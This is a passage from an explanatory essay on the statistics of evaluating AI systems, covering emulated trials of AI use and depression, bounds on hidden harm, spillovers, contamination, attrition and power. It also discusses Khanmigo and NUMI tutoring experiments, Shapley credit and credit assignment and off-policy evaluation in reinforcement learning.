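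Target trial emulation is a more disciplined way to use such data. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could take part, what counts as treatment, when follow-up starts and what they would measure at the end. They then look for people in existing records who fit the criteria, and weight them so that the treated and untreated groups are similar in age, income, earlier symptoms and other recorded traits. The method needs records on many people, so it can't be used for the AI strategist, whose evaluators have to look for comparisons within a single war.

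*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three waves of a US survey between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 adults, 2,862 were using AI at least several times a week at the start. At follow-up, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.94 to 0.59, so the data are consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. The researchers, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, write that findings from earlier one-time surveys "may have arisen from confounding".

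That is plausible, but the emulated trial can be confounded too. Weighting balances only what the survey recorded. If people in secure office jobs use AI more and are also less prone to depression, and the survey describes their jobs only roughly, their lower risk could hide a harm from AI. Changes between the waves can also confound the comparison. Somebody who loses a job may start using AI to write applications and become depressed because of the job loss. People who tried AI, felt worse and had stopped by the first survey could also distort the result. They would count as infrequent users, leaving mostly people who tolerate AI well among the frequent users.

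The category of "frequent users" also includes both people who have a chatbot summarise reports at work and people who confide in one every night. If one frequent user in a hundred got worse by 10 points, a serious deterioration on this scale, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, which is well within the interval. Perlis and colleagues found no significant differences in effect between kinds of people, but they say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people. The result is decent evidence against a large average effect over a few months, but it provides very little evidence about the heaviest users of companion chatbots.

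### How many people a good average can hide

Even a trial that assigns people by a perfect lottery leaves the share of people harmed uncertain. Suppose 60 per cent of people pass an exam when they use an AI system and 50 per cent pass without it, in a trial large enough to ignore chance. The average effect is a gain of 10 percentage points. The system may have helped 10 per cent of people and made no difference to the rest, or it may have helped 50 per cent and harmed 40 per cent.

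To see why, sort people by what would happen to them in each case. Let a be the percentage who would succeed either way. Since 60 per cent succeed with the system, 60 − a per cent succeed only with it, and these are the people it helps. Since 50 per cent succeed without it, 50 − a per cent succeed only without it, and these are the people it harms. Everyone else fails either way:

100 − a − (60 − a) − (50 − a) = a − 10

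None of these percentages can be negative. The last one requires a to be at least 10, and the share harmed requires it to be at most 50. The share harmed, 50 − a, can therefore be anything from 0 to 40 per cent. Both extremes give exactly the same trial results:

| What would happen to the person | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 50% | 10% |
| Succeeds only with the system | 10% | 50% |
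| Succeeds only without the system | 0% | 40% |
| Fails either way | 40% | 0% |

In general, if the success rates are p₁ with the system and p₀ without it, the share harmed, h, satisfies:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A harmed person fails with the system and would have succeeded without it, so the upper limit on the number of people harmed is the number of failures with the system or the number of successes without it, whichever is smaller. More participants won't narrow this range, because we can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person.

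When bad outcomes are rare, the range is much narrower. Luettgau and colleagues checked how many people moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or got reliably worse, between the start of the trial and the follow-up. The figure was about 6 to 8 per cent in every condition. If we take it as 7 per cent for both advice and hobbies, then between 0 and 7 per cent of people got worse because they talked about their problems instead of a hobby. The share is 0 if the same people would have got worse in either group, and 7 per cent if advice made that many people worse and kept an equal number from getting worse. The identical rates are reassuring about the balance of harm and benefit, but people running a service with a million users would still want to know how many users the advice made worse.

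Evaluators can narrow the range by splitting people into groups using something measured before the lottery. Suppose half of the people in the 60-and-50 example are confident users, of whom 90 per cent succeed with the system and 80 per cent without it. In the other half, the rates are 30 and 20 per cent. The system can harm at most 10 per cent of the confident users, because only 10 per cent of them fail with it. It can harm at most 20 per cent of the others, because only 20 per cent of them would have succeeded without it. Overall, it can then harm at most 15 per cent of people, instead of 40. Splitting people into groups can also reveal harm. If a group's success rate is 60 per cent without the system and 50 per cent with it, the system must have harmed at least a tenth of that group, even if the overall success rate went up.

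In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their answer. Among the majority who had chosen AI, those assigned to it gave much higher ratings for empathy and enjoyment than those assigned to a human. People who had chosen a human showed no significant difference on those ratings. The AI's replies were no more empathetic in one group than in the other, as scored by a language model. An average over all participants would have supported the claim that AI gives better emotional support, and a trial that recruited only people who preferred AI would have supported it more strongly.

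The researchers recorded people's choices before the conversation, so the lottery still protects this comparison. Splitting the data afterwards until some group looks harmed is much less reliable. With 20 groups and no real effect, an evaluator who uses the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about one false alarm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns both that an average can hide a harmed group and that poorly designed searches for such groups produce unreliable findings. It is better to name a few groups in advance, such as people who already live alone, and to recruit enough people from each.

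### When one person's AI affects another person

The comparison so far assumes that giving the system to one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. That is rarely true of pupils in the same class. A pupil with an AI tutor may explain fractions to a friend in the control group, whose score then also rises. This spillover makes a good tutor look less effective than it is.

Spillovers can also hide harm. Suppose an AI companion leads its users to spend less time with their friends, and some of those friends are in the control group. Both groups get lonelier, so the difference between them may be close to zero.

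Competition can produce an effect that disappears when everyone gets the system. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, half of them with an AI assistant that improves their applications. If the assisted half gets 14 of the jobs and the other half gets 6, the success rates are 28 and 12 per cent, and the trial shows a gain of 16 percentage points. But 20 per cent would get a job whether everybody had the assistant or nobody did. The gain is real for an individual deciding whether to use the assistant, but a government that offers it to all job seekers will see no more of them in work unless better applications lead employers to create more jobs or fill them sooner.

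A common remedy is to randomly assign whole classes, schools or towns, so that most people who affect each other are in the same group. Researchers can also measure the spillover by varying the share of people who get the system. For example, they might give a tutor to all the pupils in some schools, half in others and none in the rest. If pupils without the tutor do better in the half-and-half schools than in the schools with none, their classmates' tutors probably helped them.

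### When the control group uses AI anyway

It is now hard to find a control group that doesn't use AI. Before the trial by Fang and colleagues began, only 16 per cent of participants had never used ChatGPT by text, and Shi and colleagues cite a figure of about 25 per cent for the share of people who use AI for emotional support. In a school trial such as Khanmigo's, pupils in the control classes may have a chatbot on their phones. Researchers call a control group contaminated when it gets some of the treatment it is meant to go without.

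Suppose a new assistant improves some outcome by 10 points compared with no AI, and the usual chatbot improves it by 6. If 20 per cent of the control group use the usual chatbot, the trial will find:

10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 points

If the share rises to 90 per cent, the result drops to 4.6 points, though the assistant works as well as before. In a trial that lasts several years, this drop could look like fade-out. Trials of successive versions could also make progress seem to have stalled, when in fact more of the control group has started using AI.

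Contact with AI during the study may speed this up. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1 per cent of people who had talked to an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues also reanalysed the 981-person ChatGPT trial and found that a month of daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. If such preferences last, a control group that tries a chatbot at the first session may keep using one at home.

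Researchers can forbid a control group to use AI for a few weeks, but the experiment then measures the effect of taking AI away from people who are used to it. People who give up a chatbot after relying on it for a year may struggle for a while, which would make the group with AI look better. People who never started might have kept the friends, habits or skills that those who quit have to rebuild.

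It is usually better to let the control group carry on as normal and record which systems it uses and how much. The trial then compares this AI with the usual one, which is the comparison a school needs when choosing between products. A government can't use it to learn whether teenagers would be better off with no AI companions at all. That would take a comparison with places or age groups where few people use them yet, and these are becoming scarce.

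### Losing people on the way

Long follow-ups lose participants, and those who leave are rarely a random selection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later, but only 439 (37.1 per cent) replied. Suppose half of those who replied were doing worse than before. The share of the original group doing worse could then be anywhere from 19 per cent, if nobody who failed to reply was doing worse, to 81 per cent, if all of them were.

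The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results accordingly. It works best when something affects whether people reply but not their well-being, such as a random difference in how many reminders they got. Without that, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the people who left. In the emulated depression trial, an even smaller share returned, 16.3 per cent, and it is impossible to tell from the returned questionnaires whether frequent AI users who became depressed were less likely to answer again.

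Equal drop-out rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. People with the assistant might leave because they feel better and have lost interest, while people in the control group might leave because they feel worse and are disappointed. If both groups lost 20 per cent of their members this way, the assistant would look less helpful than it is, because the results would leave out the people who did best with it and those who did worst without it.

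The UK trial kept about 95 per cent of its participants, partly by raising their pay from at least £12 an hour in the first session to £18 in the second. That retention is excellent for measuring average well-being but less reassuring for rare harms, because the missing 5 per cent is nearly as large as the share who got worse. If 7 per cent of those who returned had deteriorated, the true share among everyone who started could be anywhere from just under 7 to nearly 12 per cent. An evaluator mainly concerned with rare harms should spend part of the budget on finding the people who stopped answering, even if that means recruiting fewer people at the start.

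## Separating the system's contribution from other causes

Even if every participant stays to the end, a trial can miss a real effect. Pupils' test scores also depend on earlier teachers, help at home, illness and luck with the questions. A lottery balances these causes between the groups on average, but they still make scores vary, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

### How many pupils a trial needs

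Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80 per cent, with the standard 5 per cent threshold for significance. If each group has n pupils, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. To clear the threshold four times out of five, the true effect d must be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 of these reach the threshold, and the other 0.84 leave room for bad luck. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

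n per group = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD takes about 175 people per group, 0.15 SD takes 700 and 0.05 SD takes 6,300. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A trial with just enough pupils to detect a gain of 0.30 SD at the end of the course therefore has only a 29 per cent chance of detecting what remains after half the gain has faded.

The formula assumes that the lottery assigns pupils one by one. If it assigns whole classes, each pupil adds less information, as with the schools in Eedi's trial, and the evaluator has to multiply n by:

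1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pupils in a class, and ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and ρ = 0.15, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6.

| True effect | Pupils per group, assigned singly | Pupils per group, assigned by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 | 800 (32 classes) |
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 3,200 (128 classes) |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 29,000 (1,160 classes) |

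Testing more pupils in each class adds little information. At ρ = 0.15, a class of 25 provides as much information as 5.4 unrelated pupils, and no class, however large, can provide more than 6.7 (1/0.15). In the college trial where an AI assistant lowered grades, Barshay reports that the researcher randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to use it. If each professor taught one class and ρ were 0.15, each group would provide at most as much information as 100 unrelated students, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 SD or more. The trial compared the same courses, which should lower that threshold somewhat.

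Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose a tutor's true effect is 0.05 SD and the trial's standard error is 0.10 SD. An estimated gain must be at least about 0.20 SD to be statistically significant, so any significant gain will be about four or more times the true effect.

The easiest remedy is to adjust for what students already knew. In the Khanmigo trial, adjusting for starting scores cut the standard error from 0.046 to 0.019 SD. Getting the same precision by recruiting more students would have taken almost six times as many. With only end-of-trial tests, the estimated gain would have been 0.003 SD per term, indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment raised it to 0.040 SD because the students with Khanmigo happened to start slightly behind.

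### Khanmigo in remedial lessons

Khanmigo is a chatbot built into Khan Academy, a website with mathematics exercises and videos. It gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. In *One Click Away*, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low tested the two together over the school years 2024–25 and 2025–26. The district they studied already gave students who were behind in mathematics an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each of the 18 schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. Of the 53 grades, 28 were assigned to the programme and 25 were not.

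Students in the chosen grades averaged about 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, while those in the control grades had their usual remedial lessons. For these lessons, four schools used only programs such as IXL and Zearn, ten combined programs with teaching, and four used no software. Attendance was 94 per cent in both groups, so the programme changed what students did in the sessions but not how many they attended.

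The gain was about 0.06 SD per school year, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.13. It was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme improved. Both come from a test called MAP, whose scores also determine which exercises Khan Academy gives each student, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low also registered the state's mathematics test as a main outcome, and those results will be a useful check.

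Students who caught up left the remedial sessions, and 40 per cent of the sample had left by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low still counted these students, even though they no longer used the programme. Excluding them would make the comparison unfair, because if a programme works, its best students leave the sessions sooner and those who remain are the ones it helped least. Among students still in the sessions, those with Khanmigo had started 0.09 SD behind the controls, whereas the full sample had no significant starting gap.

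Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a larger figure of 0.14 SD. He describes it as the result for students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. In fact, Oreopoulos and Low got it by dividing the second-year gain among everyone by the share of time that students spent in the programme:

0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

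The estimate of 0.14 assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice, and it is too high if they kept some. It is a sensible estimate of what a full year in the programme might do, but it adds no evidence to the smaller figure, and its margin of error is larger by the same factor as the estimate itself.

### Did the tutor help, or only the practice?

Khan credits the gain to Khan Academy and Khanmigo together. Chalkbeat takes it as a sign that Khan Academy has value. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, goes further and concludes that the tutor "didn't add anything". Only Khan's claim matches what the lottery compared. Students in the chosen grades got a new set of exercises, a rule for moving through them, more uniform sessions and an AI tutor all at once, and no group got Khan Academy without the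 tutor.

Students seldom used Khanmigo, which is the best reason to doubt that it contributed much. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Although 96 per cent of the students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 per cent of all messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

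Oreopoulos and Low also compared the gain with earlier evidence on Khan Academy without AI. Their trial implies a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice, while an earlier study found an average of 0.0047, and 0.0086 in classrooms that used their time well. Practice alone could therefore explain the whole result. But the standard error on the trial's figure is 0.0040, so it is also compatible with a tutor that doubled the value of an hour's practice, or one that reduced it. The earlier study found lower returns for weaker students, so the trial's above-average figure is a little surprising. Closer supervision or the tutor may account for it.

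A third comparison, among students with access to Khanmigo, provides only limited evidence about its effect. Students who mastered more skills improved more. Those who chatted more also improved slightly more, but this link disappeared once the researchers held the number of mastered skills constant. If Khanmigo helps students by getting them to master skills, holding that number constant removes the effect an evaluator is trying to measure. The researchers treat these results as descriptive because nobody assigned students to chat.

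The evidence makes a large contribution from Khanmigo unlikely, but it can't exclude a modest one, particularly for the minority who used it often. To measure that contribution, researchers would need a comparison group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Suppose the tutor adds 0.03 SD a year, half of the total gain. Given a standard error of 0.035 per year, detecting that difference with the same design would take about eleven times as many schools, or nearly 200. Switching the tutor on or off for individual students would need far fewer schools, but some students without it would see it on a classmate's screen.

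### The user's own effort

A tutor that only answers questions helps only when pupils ask them, so its total gain is roughly the number of useful conversations multiplied by the average gain from each. Ten conversations worth 0.3 points each add 3 points to a pupil's score, and so do thirty worth 0.1 points each. A trial that measured only the total could not distinguish between these cases, but the developer needs to know whether to improve the tutor or get pupils to use it more. The message logs from Tennessee suggest that low use was the problem, but they don't show how much pupils would gain from using the tutor more.

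In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, easier to reach by having the chat open by default shortly after a page loaded, but the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change. It has since redesigned Khanmigo to offer help automatically after a wrong answer, so the trial provides little evidence about the current version.

Effort also distorts comparisons when users decide how much to use a system. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that an Arizona school district introduced to 6,000 middle schoolers. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. As with the people who chose to follow a chatbot's advice, motivation may explain the difference. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to settle the question with a randomised trial.

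But subtracting all effort from a system's effect would be wrong. Goblins lets students talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and Jing Liu, who ran the study, suspects that this made them want to use the tutor. If he is right, the tutor caused some of their extra practice, and adjusting for that practice would remove part of the tutor's effect.

Students may also put in effort because their school schedules time for it. According to Barshay, a rule of thumb in education technology is that about 5 per cent of students use a product as directed, and only 6 per cent used Goblins for half an hour a week. The Tennessee students averaged half an hour a week on Khan Academy because their school set aside compulsory time for it. A district that buys the same licence but leaves students to practise at home shouldn't expect the same gain.

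### Testing two parts at once

An experiment in the same Tennessee district did separate the effect of an AI tutor from that of the software around it. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics platform called NUMI. Nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 used it for one lesson in March 2026, and 6,327 of them took a short test about a week later.

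All students got videos, exercises and immediate feedback. A lottery at login decided three things independently for each student:

- With ordinary support, a wrong answer brought up a worked solution. With AI support, students could also get a hint on the first step, and after a mistake the tutor led them through the problem.
- Some students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, which the researchers call a mastery rule. Others could move on after trying one question.
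- Each student practised one of two topics, but the test covered both.

An experiment that tests every combination like this has a factorial design. Every student helps answer the questions about both AI and the mastery rule. The design also reveals interactions, where the effect of one part depends on whether the other is present. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected an interaction because a student who can skip ahead after a mistake has little reason to listen to a tutor, while one who needs three correct answers has to understand what went wrong. The lottery also assigned students individually, which avoided the penalty for assigning whole classes.

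During the lesson, with ordinary support, the mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right in the first exercise by 29 percentage points. A week later, it had made no detectable difference. Students may have kept guessing until they got a lucky streak, or learned the method and forgotten it. The AI tutor slowed students down, and they got through fewer questions. Under the mastery rule, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the attempt after a mistake, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. That comparison is less reliable than the others because the tutor also changed which students made mistakes.

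The average number of correct answers on the practised topic, out of two questions in the later test, was:

| | No mastery rule | Mastery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support | 0.780 | 0.740 |
| AI support | 0.739 | 0.784 |

The interaction is the effect of AI with the rule minus its effect without the rule:

(0.784 − 0.740) − (0.739 − 0.780) = 0.085

The interaction between AI and the rule is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and fits the researchers' hypothesis. But about half of it comes from the low score of students who had AI without the rule, and students with both scored about the same as students with neither (0.784 against 0.780). When the researchers subtracted each student's score on the unpractised topic, which removes some of the differences in ability, the interaction dropped to 0.040, with a standard error of 0.048.

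Oreopoulos and colleagues put most weight on the first exercise, which nearly everyone reached. Under the mastery rule, 40.2 per cent of students with AI answered the matching test question correctly, compared with 37.0 per cent of those with ordinary support. There was almost no difference on the unpractised topic, as one would expect if the tutor had taught students the material they practised. The 3.2-point difference on the matching question is a promising hint of an effect, with a p-value of 0.065. With about 1,600 students in each of these two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 5 points or more.

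Detecting an interaction between parts takes an especially large sample. An interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect of either part, so detecting one of the same size as that effect takes four times as many students. If the interaction is half that size, it takes sixteen times as many. Each part that can be on or off also doubles the number of groups, so five parts make 32 groups. In practice, an evaluator has to choose two or three parts that someone might change.

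A longer NUMI experiment would be worth running, because one lesson can't show how using such a tutor every week affects students. But it wouldn't settle what Khanmigo contributed in the remedial sessions, because NUMI's tutor stepped in after mistakes, while Khanmigo mostly waited for a message.

### Dividing the credit when causes work together

Suppose researchers have solved all these problems and know the results of every combination exactly. Pupils who study from a workbook score 50. An AI tutor alone adds 2 points, a teacher alone adds 4, and the two together add 10. The extra 4 points may arise because the teacher sees from the tutor's records who is stuck, and gets pupils to use the tutor properly.

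One way to assign credit is to remove each cause in turn. Without the tutor, the gain falls from 10 points to 4, so the tutor gets credit for 6. Without the teacher, it falls from 10 to 2, so the teacher gets 8. These credits add up to 14 points, although pupils gained only 10. This method counts 4 points twice because they appear only when the tutor and teacher work together, and are lost when either is removed.

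The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, makes the credits add up. It imagines introducing the causes one after another, in every possible order, and averages what each adds when it arrives. The tutor adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the teacher. The teacher adds 4 points if first and 8 if second:

Tutor: (2 + 6) / 2 = 4

Teacher: (4 + 8) / 2 = 6

The different figures are useful for different decisions:

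| Decision | Comparison | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tutor to pupils who have no teacher | Tutor alone against neither | 2 |
| Buy or cancel the tutor in a class with a teacher | Both against teacher alone | 6 |
| Remove the teacher and keep the tutor | Both against tutor alone | 8 |
| Pay for both where pupils have neither | Both against neither | 10 |
| Divide a fixed bonus between supplier and teachers | Shapley value | 4 and 6 |

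Using the wrong figure can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a school will pay for a product only if it adds at least 5 points. If the school uses the Shapley value of 4, it will cancel the tutor and lose 6 points. A supplier that advertises the 6-point gain to families who teach their children at home, with no teacher, is promising three times what they will get.

Causes can also substitute for each other. If an AI tutor and a human tutor each add 6 points alone but only 7 together, removing either one lowers the gain by just 1 point. Crediting each tutor with the loss from its removal therefore accounts for only 2 of the 7 points, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Similarly, an AI product may add less to lessons that already use good software. Stanford SCALE reports that AI support for human tutors can be particularly effective when those tutors are inexperienced or poorly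 rated, which suggests that the tool partly makes up for skills that better tutors already have.

The pupils' four scores of 50, 52, 54 and 60 are enough to make every decision about what to buy or cancel. They don't determine how to divide the 4 extra points between the two causes, since those points need both. The Shapley value divides them equally, which is a reasonable rule for sharing a bonus, but no further experiment could show that an equal division is correct.

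The shares also depend on which causes someone chooses to list. Suppose the list also includes the pupils' own effort, without which neither the tutor nor the teacher achieves anything. Averaging over the six possible orders then gives effort 4.3 points, the teacher 3.3 and the tutor 2.3. The tutor's share drops from 4 to 2.3, although the software and every pupil's score are the same as before.

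Taken at face value, the NUMI estimates show that AI support lowered the score on the practised topic by 0.041 without the mastery rule and raised it by 0.044 with the rule. The Shapley value of AI support is the average of these two effects, which is practically zero. A school that saw only this average would think that AI support makes no difference, but the separate estimates weakly suggest using it with the mastery rule or not at all.

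## Which step in a long interaction made the difference

The Shapley value can divide a gain between a tutor and a teacher because an experimenter can include or leave out each one. Separating the effects of the tutor's individual messages is harder, since there are many and each one changes what the pupil says next. Suppose an AI tutor and a pupil work on fractions for 20 turns, each consisting of a message from the tutor and the pupil's reply. Two weeks later the pupil scores 64 in an exam. The developer wants to know which messages helped, to train the tutor to write more like them, but has only one score for all 20 messages.

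Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Researchers now study this problem mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that later researchers accept Minsky's description of the problem but have never agreed on a formula for credit.

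Most algorithms use a formula based on average results. Call everything in the conversation so far the state, s, and the tutor's next message the action, a. The tutor's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next message from what it has seen so far. V(s) is the average exam score of pupils who reach state s if the tutor carries on as usual. Q(s, a) is their average if the tutor sends message a now and then carries on as usual. The credit due to the message is the difference:

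A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If pupils at a given point in the conversation go on to average 60, and those who get a particular hint there average 61.5, we credit the hint with 1.5 points. That figure depends on what the tutor does later. A good question at turn 7 may not raise scores at all if the tutor always gives away the answer at turn 8.

### Waiting for the exam

The simplest way to estimate the credit is to credit every turn with the final result and average over many sessions. Suppose the tutor chooses at random between a hint and a full explanation at turn 7. The developer then compares the average exam scores of the pupils who got each. This estimate is unbiased, and with enough sessions it approaches the true effect, whatever happens in the other 19 turns and the two weeks before the exam.

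It is also very noisy, because all those other events affect the score. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the hint is worth half a point more than the explanation, the effect is 0.05 SD. Detecting it takes about 6,300 pupils per group, or 12,600 sessions in total. If the tutor chooses between a hint and an explanation by coin toss at every turn, the developer can use the same sessions for all 20 comparisons, but should then expect about one false alarm even if no turn matters.

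A tutor may give hints when a pupil seems close to the solution and explanations when the pupil is lost, so sessions with hints end in better scores even if hints are no more effective. AI tutors have an advantage over human ones because the log can contain all the input the model had when it wrote a message. Comparing hints and explanations that followed identical conversations would therefore remove the confounding. After a few turns, however, hardly any two conversations are identical, so the developer has to group similar ones. If the group "one mistake so far" contains both careless and confused pupils, the comparison can be confounded again.

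### Predicting the exam instead

To reduce the noise, a developer can train a model to predict the exam score from the conversation so far. Each turn then gets the change in the prediction:

credit = prediction after the turn − prediction before it

If the prediction rises from 58 to 61 at turn 7, that turn is credited with 3 points immediately, so a fever on the day of the exam can't affect the figure. Researchers call the prediction a value estimate. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to train one, moves each turn's prediction towards the next turn's, so training doesn't have to wait for the end of every session.

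The drawback is that a wrong value estimate introduces bias. Suppose the model predicts the exam score from the number of correct answers so far, because in past sessions pupils who answered correctly had usually understood. A new tutor that supplies the answer for the pupil to repeat will raise the prediction just as much as one that gets the pupil to work it out. Recording ten times as many predictions will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that such an estimate may stay biased permanently when the state leaves out something important, which here is the pupil's understanding.

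Delay makes both approaches worse. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward. Averaging final results also works less well, because the number of states that a late reward affects can grow exponentially too.

Many algorithms mix the two approaches and give more credit to recent steps. If credit shrinks by 10 per cent for each turn further back, turn 3 gets about a sixth as much as turn 20 (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17). This divides credit poorly if the tutor cleared up the pupil's misconception at turn 3 and said goodbye at turn 20. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept time as a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but argue that an algorithm can learn something better.

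### Working backwards from the result

*RUDDER* uses reward redistribution, which moves the final reward back to the steps that seem to have produced it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a neural network on completed episodes to predict the result from the whole sequence of states and actions, then give each step the amount it changes the prediction. A cruder version gives every step the same share, so our pupil's 64 points would become 3.2 for each of the 20 turns. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists this version among earlier methods.

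Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution doesn't change which policy is best, because the credits in each episode still add up to the original reward. This guarantee helps a developer who trains a tutor on the credits, since a poor redistribution only slows training down. It doesn't help an evaluator who wants to read the credits as the effects of single messages, because that requires the tutor to have caused every change in the predicted score. If the pupil mentions at turn 7 that her mother teaches mathematics, the predicted score may jump even though the tutor did nothing to raise it. If the session ends with a quiz, the network may also learn to predict the exam score from the quiz alone, so the teaching that produced the good quiz result gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away.

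Hindsight credit assignment, the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues, starts from the outcome and looks at how likely the action was, given that outcome. Suppose the tutor gives a hint at turn 7 in half of all sessions, but in 60 per cent of the sessions after which the pupil passed. The hindsight ratio is:

0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the pass rate after a hint divided by the overall pass rate. If 50 per cent of pupils pass overall, 60 per cent after a hint and 40 per cent without one, the ratio for a hint is 1.2. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1 and drops out of the calculation, along with the noise it would have added. In this example, the ratio contains the same information as a comparison of pass rates. It becomes more useful than that comparison when a model learns the ratios for many states at once and can apply them to sessions it has not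 seen. The method therefore needs an accurate model of which actions preceded which outcomes, and with one late exam per pupil, the data for such a model are scarce.

Another approach is to remove the effect of luck from the outcome. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses information from after the action to hold outside factors constant. If a fever lowers a pupil's exam score by 12 points, it makes sense to compare her with other pupils who had a fever. This works only for events that the action didn't influence. If the tutor's hint at turn 7 led the pupil to do more homework, comparing her with pupils who did the same amount would remove part of the hint's effect, just as holding chat time constant distorted the comparison between voice and text in the ChatGPT trial.

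Developers of software agents face the same difficulty. *TRACER* (2026) uses a single reward per session to train agents to decide how much information to keep from each tool. It divides the penalty for lost information equally among the active tools, then uses a learned model to predict how much lower the penalty would have been if the agent had kept all of one tool's information. Like the other methods, it uses a model to estimate a counterfactual that nobody observed, so the credit it assigns is only as accurate as the model's predictions.

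### Judging a new tutor by old conversations

A developer with a new version of the tutor may only need to know whether it would have produced better exam scores than the old one, not what each message contributed. The developer already has thousands of recorded conversations with known results. Using records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would have done is called off-policy evaluation.

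The standard method gives more weight to conversations that the new tutor would have been likely to have. For each turn, the evaluator divides the probability that the new tutor would have sent the recorded message by the probability that the old one would. The weight of the whole conversation is the product over all turns:

w = (new₁ / old₁) × (new₂ / old₂) × … × (new₂₀ / old₂₀)

Multiplying each exam score by its weight and averaging the results then gives an unbiased estimate of the new tutor's average score. This requires that the recorded probabilities are right and that the old tutor sometimes took each action the new one might take.

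Suppose the old tutor chose between hints and explanations with equal probability, and the new one gives hints 72 per cent of the time. Each hint multiplies the weight by 1.44 and each explanation by 0.56. A conversation with ten of each has a weight of 0.12, one with 14 hints and six explanations has a weight of about 5, and one with 20 hints has a weight of nearly 1,500. A few pupils who happened to get almost only hints can therefore determine the result.

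The loss of information depends on the average squared weight, which in this example is about 1.2 per turn. If the turns are alike, n recorded conversations are worth roughly this many conversations with the new tutor, where T is the number of turns:

n / 1.2^T

With 10,000 conversations of 20 turns, that is about 260. With 50 turns, it is about one.

A language model makes things worse, because it chooses among countless possible messages instead of two. The probability of a 50-word message is itself a product of at least 50 probabilities, so two versions of a model can give very different probabilities to the same sentence. Weights on exact wording may be useless after a single turn. Evaluators have several remedies, all of which cost something:

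| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cap the largest weights and rescale the rest | The estimate drifts towards the old tutor's results |
| Weight only the type of message, such as hint or explanation | Assumes that both tutors' hints are equally good |
| Change the tutor's behaviour in only a few turns | Says little about a tutor that differs throughout |
| Replace the later turns with a value estimate | Brings in the value estimate's errors |
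| Combine weights with a value estimate | Corrects some of those errors, but extreme weights still add noise |
| Make the old tutor choose more randomly | Pupils get messages that the tutor considers second best |

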